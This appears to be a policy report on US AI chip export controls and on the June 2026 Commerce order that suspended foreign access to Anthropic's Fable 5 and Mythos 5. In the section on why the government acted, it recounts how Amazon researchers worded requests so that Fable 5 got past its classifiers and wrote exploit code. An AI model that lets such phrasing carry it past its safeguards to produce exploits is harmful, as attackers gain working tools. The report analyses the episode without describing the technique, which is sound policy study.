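Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, so a B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Like TPP, this measure leaves out memory speed.

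The most thorough estimate of smuggling is in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It estimates with 90 percent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch started from indictments and press investigations, which together point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, and then allowed for undetected smuggling.

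The bottom of Epoch's range is close to the amount already supported by some evidence, so it allows for almost no undetected smuggling. It seems very unlikely that so little went undetected. On the other hand, indictments and news stories contain unproven allegations, and some of the missing chips may be in a warehouse. The allowance for undetected cases is the least certain part of the estimate, and it accounts for more than half of the median.

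Two other methods give a rough check. In one, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Listings that gave the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. CNAS (2025) calculated that the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers have an incentive to exaggerate, and two may advertise the same shipment.

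The other check uses customs data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes as consistent with smuggling. If a server with eight H100s costs $300,000, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 85,000 chips, or an eighth of Epoch's median estimate. Some of the gap may be lawful trade, because China counts imports by the country where they were made. A Malaysian server that a trader lawfully sends through Hong Kong can therefore appear in China's data as an import from Malaysia without appearing in Malaysia's data as an export to China.

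Rented computing power is harder to measure because it leaves no customs record and cloud companies rarely disclose their customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) starts by estimating how much is available to rent worldwide. It counts roughly 20 million H100-equivalents supplied by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips from 2022 through 2025, then subtracts sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services, which leaves about 16 million. Further deductions, including the computing power set aside for American frontier labs, leave about 9 million for anyone in the world to rent.

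That figure is the most that Chinese companies could rent, but renting just 7 percent of it would match Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. Renting also carried far less legal risk, so a policy that dealt only with smuggling would have missed what may well be the larger source of computing power.

### The headquarters rule and the year of doubt

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with subsidiaries first. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the October 2023 rule that also dropped the link-speed test, added a license requirement for any buyer that is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is. The requirement took effect that November, so BIS presumes denial when ByteDance seeks top chips for its own data center in Malaysia.

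In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the far more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* required a license for the strongest chips everywhere in the world, with exceptions for buyers who raised no security concerns. The rule grouped countries into three tiers (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026). Companies from the United States and 18 close allies could buy almost freely, while China and other countries under an arms embargo remained shut out. Most of the world fell in between, including Singapore, Malaysia and India. BIS capped each country in this middle tier at 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

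A company in the middle tier could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without them counting against the cap, and a data center operator could apply for status as a "validated end user" and then buy much more. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), these operators would have had to meet baseline security obligations from January 2026. The rule also controlled closed model weights, since limits on chips would achieve little if anyone could send the finished model abroad.

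Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. After protests from industry and foreign governments, the Trump administration announced days before the deadline that it would not enforce the rule.

The announcement accidentally cast doubt on the ban on sales to Chinese subsidiaries. The 2023 requirement was originally in its own section of the regulations. The Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips out of that section, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. An exporter selling Blackwells to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could therefore argue that the only provision against the sale was one BIS had said it would not enforce.

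BIS rejected that argument more than a year later, in guidance issued on May 31, 2026, which said that exporters still needed a license to sell to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Mondaq (2026), a site that republishes law firms' analyses, gives Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates as examples of where this applies. BIS reasoned that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so its promise not to enforce that rule had never covered the requirement. BIS had surely meant this all along, since nobody in the administration had proposed exempting these subsidiaries from the controls. But the regulations support its reading less clearly, because BIS itself had moved the requirement into the Diffusion Rule before setting that rule aside.

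The guidance also doesn't require "bona fide" data center operators to stop using, storing or servicing chips they already have, as long as their activities are consistent with the EAR, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Members of Congress attacked this passage as an amnesty for smuggled Blackwells. On paper it is narrower, since smuggling is not consistent with the EAR. But it seems to let Chinese subsidiaries keep using chips they bought during the year when the rules were in doubt, at least until BIS gives further notice.

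### The remote access rule

The guidance did not cover chip rentals. On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule on them, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written. It took effect three days later. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of the headquarters requirement, reasoning that if a Chinese company may not buy the chips abroad without a license, it should not be able to rent large numbers of them either.

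The central provision is an end-use control. Anyone who exports an advanced AI chip, or moves or resells one abroad, needs a license if they have "knowledge" that it will go into a data center that supplies a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so ignoring obvious signs does not exempt a seller. Sellers and operators must also investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. BIS reviews applications case by case, so a large rental faces a more lenient standard than a purchase of the same chips by a Chinese subsidiary.

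BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is equivalent to about 758 H100s, or 333 of the faster B200s, which would fit in five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. This is low by the standards of frontier training. If a company rented 758 H100s and ran them on 16-bit numbers at 40 percent of their peak speed, a respectable rate, they would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. They would need more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. However, they could adapt an existing model or serve one to a fair number of customers.

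Morrison Foerster draws attention to several details that make the control broader than it first appears:

- **Linked data centers.** BIS adds up the computing power of data centers that share work and data over a network as a unified whole. An operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing one cluster among three buildings.
- **Changes of use.** An operator that buys chips for Malaysian customers and later rents them to a company in Shanghai needs a license at that point if the rental exceeds the threshold. This applies even if the operator got the chips secondhand.
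- **Foreign-made servers.** The usual exemption for goods with little American content doesn't apply. A chip remains under control after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a larger machine.

Data centers that were already renting this much to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which pick products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because it does not regard them as the same kind of threat.

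The legal status of older deals is in dispute. Morrison Foerster considers some of what BIS wrote about past rentals to Chinese companies "contestable". Wiley Rein's lawyers think that, before November, US export controls did not stop data centers from offering remote access to customers in places where exporting the chips themselves would have required a license. The operators' case looks strong because they could point to two BIS opinions in their favor, so BIS would be punishing companies for following its own advice if it treated the old rentals as violations.

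A separate provision tackles smuggling. Since November 19, exporters have needed a license to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt as long as the exporter meets reporting requirements, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly.

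As a result, Microsoft can equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian company has to apply for one. BIS can defend the difference because it can fine an American parent or prosecute its executives much more easily than it can a local firm. The exclusion still gives American cloud companies a considerable advantage over local ones, but they are still subject to the end-use control. An American operator in Malaysia, for example, needs a license to rent 1,000 H100s to ByteDance for training.

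The rule also affects the plants that manufacture and package chips. A chip designer could order a powerful AI processor from a plant in Taiwan and describe it as something harmless. To prevent this, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out how plants could rebut a presumption that certain advanced logic chips belong to the most tightly controlled class, 3A090.a. They could do so if the designer was on an approved list or met the criteria for an "authorized" designer, or if an approved company packaged the chip. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended a deadline in that scheme.

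The November rule leaves fewer ways to rebut the presumption if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized and either it or its ultimate parent is located in a place to which AI chip exports now need a license. A small design firm in Singapore could therefore find it harder to get even an ordinary advanced chip made. BIS wants to stop Chinese designers from using such firms as fronts, but the rule will also burden honest Singaporean designers.

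BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule a year and a half after promising to. It removed the worldwide license requirement and 4E091, the classification for model weights, but kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and can revise it afterwards. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centers, so those provisions may be the most likely to change.

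### What the rule leaves open

The simplest way around the rule is to split the chips among unrelated operators so that none crosses the threshold. A Chinese company could, for example, rent 700 H100s from each of ten operators. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the internet between the sites is slow, but it would work well for inference, where each site can answer its own customers. BIS wants to prevent Chinese companies from running advanced models on foreign chips as well as from training them, and the rule looks much weaker on inference.

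A company can also hide who it is. The control depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and on what the seller knows about that. A start-up whose Chinese founders have moved its head office to Singapore may need no license if it has no parent in China. Another customer might be a front for a company in Beijing. Operators have to look into indirect ownership, but a small cloud company in Jakarta has few means of tracing it through a chain of shell companies, and it loses a customer if it finds a Chinese parent.

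The exemption for recommender systems may be hard to enforce. ByteDance and Alibaba both need a lot of computing power to recommend videos and products, and the same chips can also train language models. An operator that rents out bare machines often cannot see what its customer is running. BIS would have to rely on contracts, or on technical monitoring that customers will resist.

The rule also seems not to cover data centers inside the United States, because a chip shipped from Texas to Virginia is never exported. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia thus appears to need no license under this rule, even for computing power that would require one in Malaysia. The Remote Access Security Act would address this by letting BIS regulate the access itself.

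The end-use control does little to deter smugglers, because they already lie about the end user. The license requirement for the five countries is a greater obstacle, since BIS can now question a large order from Malaysia before the chips leave. But a smuggler can set up the next shell company in a country the requirement doesn't cover, such as Mexico or the Philippines. BIS warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new license requirements, which may make some of them more careful.

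BIS would have trouble collecting a fine from a data center owner in Johor, Malaysia, so its main threat is to cut the owner off from future American chips. That should work on an owner that plans to expand, but much less well on one that already has all the chips it needs and a Chinese customer willing to rent them for years.

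## How did the US government cut off foreign access to two AI models in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreigner access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce eased the requirement for Mythos 5 two weeks later and dropped it for both models on June 30. Fable 5 became available again on July 1. No court has decided whether letting a foreigner use a model over the internet is an export.

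### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, the less restricted version, went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that might help a cyberattack. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release of such a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

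The government already had a voluntary process, under an executive order of June 2, that let developers have officials examine a model up to 30 days before release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 in advance and approved its release (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy told senior officials that his researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) draws on several press accounts of what followed. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argued in a series of calls that the bypass was narrow, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a bad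 decision. A source familiar with Anthropic said officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not previously mentioned any threat to national security.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 on Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It was one of BIS's private "is informed" letters. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic needed a license to send either model out of the United States, move it between or within foreign countries, or release it to a foreign person inside the United States. The requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it, and violations carried criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic shut both models down that night.

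Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day after that. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On June 26 he partly lifted them. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that he exempted more than 100 American companies and agencies, listed in an annex, letting them use Mythos 5 without a license. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

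### Why the government acted

The government's main stated reason was the bypass. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers worded their requests so that Fable 5 pointed out a number of software weaknesses and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says it then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses, and every model tested could write the exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the bypass gave foreign hackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models, including a Chinese one.

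David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, described the finding as far more serious. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and officials then acted reluctantly. An official gave Axios another reason (*Scoop*, 2026): the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks.

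Neither side disputes that a bypass existed or that Anthropic left Fable 5 running until the letter came, but they disagree about how much the bypass proved. Officials said other models posed less risk because none was as capable as Mythos, and this is a reasonable answer to Anthropic's comparison. Bypassing a weaker model's safeguards exposes only that model's abilities, whereas a deeper bypass of Fable 5 might have exposed the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself rates above that of all but the most skilled human experts.

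Anthropic replies that it had planned for small failures. It set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would reach only safe material. It says Amazon's technique reached only such material. It also says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, agreed that both the original and the improved safeguards were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, and it appeared on a day when both sides wanted to sound friendly. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Fable 5 had been an emergency.

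The Washington Post, citing two unnamed White House officials, reported that the dispute had started weeks earlier over who could use Mythos. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* relays the Post's account that Anthropic had submitted a list of 111 organizations for government approval, then added about 50 more without promptly telling officials. While checking the additions, the White House found a South Korean telecommunications company that it suspected of links to China. Financial News (2026), a South Korean newspaper, adds that Anthropic took several days to identify the added organizations and that officials then began to consider export controls.

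Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that Wired later identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. SK Telecom denies having ties to China. Its business there is small, with seven employees and about $1.9 million in revenue in 2024, but other companies in its parent group have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. The White House asked Anthropic to revoke the carrier's access, and Anthropic did so immediately. According to Wired, nobody threatened export controls at that point.

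The Korean episode may explain why officials no longer trusted Anthropic, but it is a poor reason for the order itself. SK Telecom had already lost its access, and the program it had joined offered an older model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the order affected only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the Post's account, Amazon's warning was only the final trigger, after earlier concerns had built up. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, which disclosed this in its story.

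The claim that a China-linked group gained access to Mythos has even weaker support. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) relied on one unnamed person, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. The report may have been an early, garbled version of the story about SK Telecom.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and followed an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He would not say whether Jassy had warned the White House. When a member asked whether BIS had done the analysis itself, he said such assessments were CAISI's job.

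### Did Commerce have the power?

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and lawyers could then see which laws Lutnick had used. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* has the fullest analysis. Commerce had to show that it could require a license for these models, and that letting someone use them was a transaction it could license. Its case on the second point is much weaker.

Lutnick cited section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence user or serve a military-intelligence purpose. The section covers users from particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick wrote that such users might deploy the models, but he applied the requirement to all foreigners and didn't explain which intelligence uses concerned him.

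The government could defend this by pointing to the risk of diversion. Chinese intelligence officers would probably hide their identity and location, and Anthropic already forbade use from China, so an order limited to the listed countries would have changed little. BIS reasons in a similar way when it requires licenses for chips going to Malaysia. But it chose only five countries for the chip rule, because it saw a higher risk there than elsewhere, while the order on the models covered every foreign country and treated even ordinary users in countries such as Norway as possible channels to Russian intelligence.

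Lutnick also relied on 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the same section requires before it can treat a model as an emerging technology.

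At the July hearing, Kessler said there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary, because "is informed" letters don't need the sign-off from other departments that license applications do. That is probably how BIS handles such letters, but it doesn't settle whether Commerce must do more when it uses this particular power. His answer also didn't address the public notice.

Sending Anthropic's model weights abroad would clearly be an export. Letting an engineer on a work visa handle the weights in San Francisco is probably a "release" of technology, which counts as a deemed export to her home country. The order had a strong legal basis for restricting access to the weights, but it was aimed at customers, who receive only the model's answers.

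BIS's past statements weigh against treating a customer's use of the model as a release. In a 2016 rule, it said that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. A Fable 5 customer is much like someone who rents a server, since both use a machine remotely without learning how it works inside.

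The treatment of ordinary software leads to the same conclusion. The deemed export rule covers source code but not object code, the version of a program that the computer runs, even though an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct something like the source code from it. A hosted model gives users less than object code does, because they don't get a copy of the program.

The government's best argument is that a user can extract much of a model's ability without seeing its weights. In a process called distillation, a developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek have done this with its models. Commerce could argue that if enough answers can pass on what makes a model valuable, then access amounts to a slow release of the technology.

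The Harvard Law Review essay answers that object code carries a comparable risk, since people can reverse engineer it, yet the rules don't treat it as a release. The comparison is imperfect because reverse engineering is tedious, whereas distillation can be automated, and Chinese companies have apparently found it worth doing at scale. But the risk of distillation at most justifies controlling customers who send questions in bulk. It doesn't turn a single question from a tourist into an export, and Lutnick's letter didn't distinguish between the two.

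Rozenshtein suggests another theory, in which the model's answer is the export. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gave a foreigner instructions for building one, those instructions could be controlled technology, and the model would certainly have released them. This theory fits the law better and matches what officials said they feared. But it covers only dangerous answers, so to ban all foreign use on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers, which was the point in dispute.

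The House, too, seems to have doubted that existing law covers remote use, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January. BIS later addressed rented chips by licensing the chip itself, but that doesn't work for a model that runs on a server in Virginia, because only questions and answers cross a border.

Other laws would not have helped much. The Diffusion Rule's unenforced control on model weights did not cover their use. The Treasury can restrict cloud services through sanctions, as it has for Russia. But the law behind those sanctions, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

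**Widely disseminated software.** The Harvard Law Review essay identifies a plausible defense for Anthropic in section 734.7, which excludes widely disseminated software from the EAR. Anthropic's description of Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" suggests wide dissemination, but those people could only use the model, not copy it or pass it on as they could with an open-weight model. To rely on the exclusion, Anthropic might have to argue that giving people access to a model amounts to distributing it, which is close to what the government needs to prove. Mythos 5 would not have qualified in any case, because only a short list of partners had access to it.

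### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that had built its product on Fable 5, sued over the order in federal court in Washington on June 23. Anthropic did not sue. Legion claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm and asked the judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials.

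Legion dropped the suit after access returned. A lawyer for Legion commented on the dismissal in a Law360 article, which her firm, Spencer Fane, publicized on July 31 in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Legion had little left to ask for once Commerce had withdrawn the order. Commerce therefore never had to defend its reading of "release" before a judge, and it can use the same reading again.

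### Why Americans lost access too

The order applied to foreigners, but an online service cannot easily identify its American users. An IP address shows roughly where a user is, but not their citizenship. Even a passport would not have been enough, because the rules exempt green card holders. A Canadian working in Seattle on a visa would need a license unless they became a permanent resident. Anthropic would have had to check every user's immigration status, and the order took effect immediately.

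Business customers made this harder. A bank in Chicago might build Fable 5 into a program that all its staff use, and Anthropic would see only the bank's account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such a control can apply to internal tools and automated agents if foreign employees or contractors use the model through them, even indirectly. The bank and every other business customer would then have to sort their staff by immigration status.

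The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein notes that this might bar some of the researchers the company needed to fix the safeguards. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted those employees and the foreign staff of the listed institutions. After that, access to Mythos 5 depended on whether an organization was on a list, which Anthropic could check in minutes.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that a complete shutdown may also have suited Anthropic politically, since it turned a restriction on foreigners into a problem for American voters and companies. That may be right, but the company faced possible criminal penalties on a Friday night, and its only apparent alternative was to check every customer's immigration status before turning the models back on.

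### What Anthropic gave in return

Lutnick wrote on June 30 that he was withdrawing the controls after BIS had evaluated the models' current risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty* reports that his letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to tell the government about malicious activity.

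In its own, more specific list, Anthropic says it will give officials expanded early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, so that they can test both before release. Anthropic will also report significant bypasses quickly, assign staff and computing power to joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry. It had also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but refuses more harmless requests from programmers.

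Most of this extends work that Anthropic was already doing with the government, but Anthropic made the new promises while two of its products were offline and only the government could restore them. The June 2 executive order calls early government testing voluntary, and Sacks had made sure that it did not create a licensing system. In July a congressman asked Kessler, the head of BIS, what would make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", so they will probably not regard the testing as optional.

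Ending the license requirement didn't restore everyone's access. When Anthropic announced that the requirement had been withdrawn, it had brought Mythos 5 back only for a set of American organizations and was still "coordinating" with the government over access for the rest of its Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

### Was it a reasonable precaution?

Officials had grounds for moving quickly. Two days after launch, a company with no obvious reason to hurt Anthropic reported a way past the safeguards of the most capable hacking model on the market. If a hostile service had found a deeper bypass that weekend, a public rulemaking would have come too late. The government had no law written for such cases, and it says it asked for a voluntary pause first. Amodei had written that month that the government should be able to block the deployment of dangerous models. Taking Fable 5 offline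 for a few days to examine the report would therefore have been defensible, even if the report turned out to be a false alarm.

Export law was a strange tool for this, though. A bypass that helps a hacker abroad also helps one in the United States, and BIS has no power under these rules to stop an American citizen in the United States from using an American product. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users, the order would have left the supposed cyber weapon available to American criminals while taking it from allied hospitals. The order removed the danger that officials described only because Anthropic couldn't comply with it as written.

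The government also gave very little explanation. Anthropic says it received only spoken evidence before the shutdown. Lutnick's letter didn't describe the bypass or set any condition for lifting the order. Some secrecy was sensible while the bypass still worked, but less so once Anthropic had blocked it. In an August 3 letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), five Democratic senators accepted that the security concern may have been real, but they still had to ask which standards and legal powers the administration was using and how a company could appeal. They warned that customers who can't predict such shutdowns will turn to Chinese models.

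This silence also made it harder to rule out that the administration was acting on a grudge. In February the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company would not agree to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. Sacks denied any connection. The quick settlement supports him, since an administration that wanted to punish Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 offline longer. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the motive was "lawfare" or "extreme national-security hawkery".

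Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, worried that the episode would discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with officials before launch and, by one account, had their approval, but it still lost the model in an afternoon. Another developer might conclude that it should share as little as possible or, as Kessler hopes, that it should clear everything in advance. Relations with Anthropic later recovered, and in September Lutnick said that the administration trusted the company again because "They've done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026).

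## Who decides which foreigners may use a frontier model?

Mostly, the companies that make frontier models decide which foreigners may use them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choose which countries they serve, and all three leave out mainland China, although no published export rule requires them to. Since the summer of 2026 the White House has also influenced who gets early access to the strongest new models. It calls this arrangement voluntary and has kept the terms private.

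### The companies' own restrictions

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China, including Hong Kong, according to Fortune (2026). Beijing also blocks most foreign chatbots on the mainland, but its internet controls don't extend to Hong Kong, where the American companies keep people out. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that Anthropic also refuses companies based in Russia, North Korea and Iran. US sanctions would forbid much of the business with Iran and North Korea anyway, but the companies have more choice about China.

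Anthropic tightened its terms in September 2025 because Chinese companies had kept using its models through subsidiaries in other countries. The new terms, described in Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), exclude organizations subject to control from an unsupported country, wherever they operate, including any in which companies from such countries hold more than 50 percent, directly or indirectly. An outside commentator quoted by the Daily Tribune (2025) called this the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the company wanted to keep its technology from Beijing's military and intelligence services, and that the rule would cost it revenue, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

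Anthropic reasons that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or help the intelligence services. The rule therefore applies regardless of how a customer behaves. Read literally, the rule excludes Volvo Cars in Sweden, because the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of the company. But a Chinese citizen who lives in Paris and works for a French company may use Claude as freely as her colleagues. The June order to Anthropic was based on nationality and immigration status instead, and it covered both her and her French colleagues.

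### How the checks work and fail

A location check starts with the user's IP address. A company can also check the country of the user's phone number and payment card. A virtual private network (VPN) defeats the IP check by sending traffic through a server elsewhere. A reseller can defeat all three checks by opening accounts in Singapore with local numbers and cards, then forwarding questions from customers in Shenzhen, so that the American company sees only heavy use by a customer in Singapore.

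Ownership is harder to check because the evidence comes mostly from the customer. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60 percent of a Cayman Islands holding company, which owns 60 percent of a Singapore start-up. Multiplying the stakes gives the Beijing company 36 percent of the start-up, which is under the 50 percent limit. But the Beijing company controls the start-up through the holding company, and Anthropic's language about control suggests that it would refuse this customer. To do so, Anthropic has to know that the holding company exists. The 50 percent test also counts only stakes held by companies, so a start-up owned by a few Chinese individuals might pass.

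An identity check requires something like a passport and a live photograph. It ties an account to a real person and makes fake accounts more expensive, but it can't show who uses the account later, and people can sell or lend verified accounts. A business may verify one administrator and then pass the model's answers to thousands of employees or customers. Sometimes users get access through another company instead of the developer. Amazon, for example, sells OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through its Bedrock cloud service (AWS, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026), so enforcing the exclusions depends partly on how well Amazon knows its customers.

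Developers can also look for suspicious behavior, such as hundreds of accounts that send similar questions day and night and probably belong to one customer. This is a reasonable way to catch someone copying a model in bulk, but it is nearly useless against a hacker who needs only twenty good answers.

### Limited releases

A company worried about what a model can do can limit its release to a short list of customers. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to the organizations in Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems before hackers had similar tools. It later extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries. OpenAI has a similar program called Daybreak.

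A short list is much easier to police than a national border because the developer knows everyone on it. But only the organizations on the list get the head start, so the choice of partners matters a lot to everyone else. At first, the two companies chose the partners themselves.

President Trump's executive order of June 2 gave the government a role in deciding which foreigners may use a frontier model. The order called for a voluntary framework to give "trusted partners" early access, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It also stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on Anthropic's two newest models, and Insurance Journal (2026) observed that the administration was now doing what its own order had ruled out.

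The administration next asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6, which the company had planned to open to everyone. OpenAI complied, announcing the model on June 26 with access for only a small group. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news".

Accounts of the government's role differ. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which sounds like a notification. But *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that only customers approved by the administration could use GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version. OpenAI also said it didn't want "this kind of government access process" to become "the long-term default", which suggests that officials did more than receive a list. Axios reported that the administration then approved a broad launch, which OpenAI set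 for July 9.

### Does the White House approve customers?

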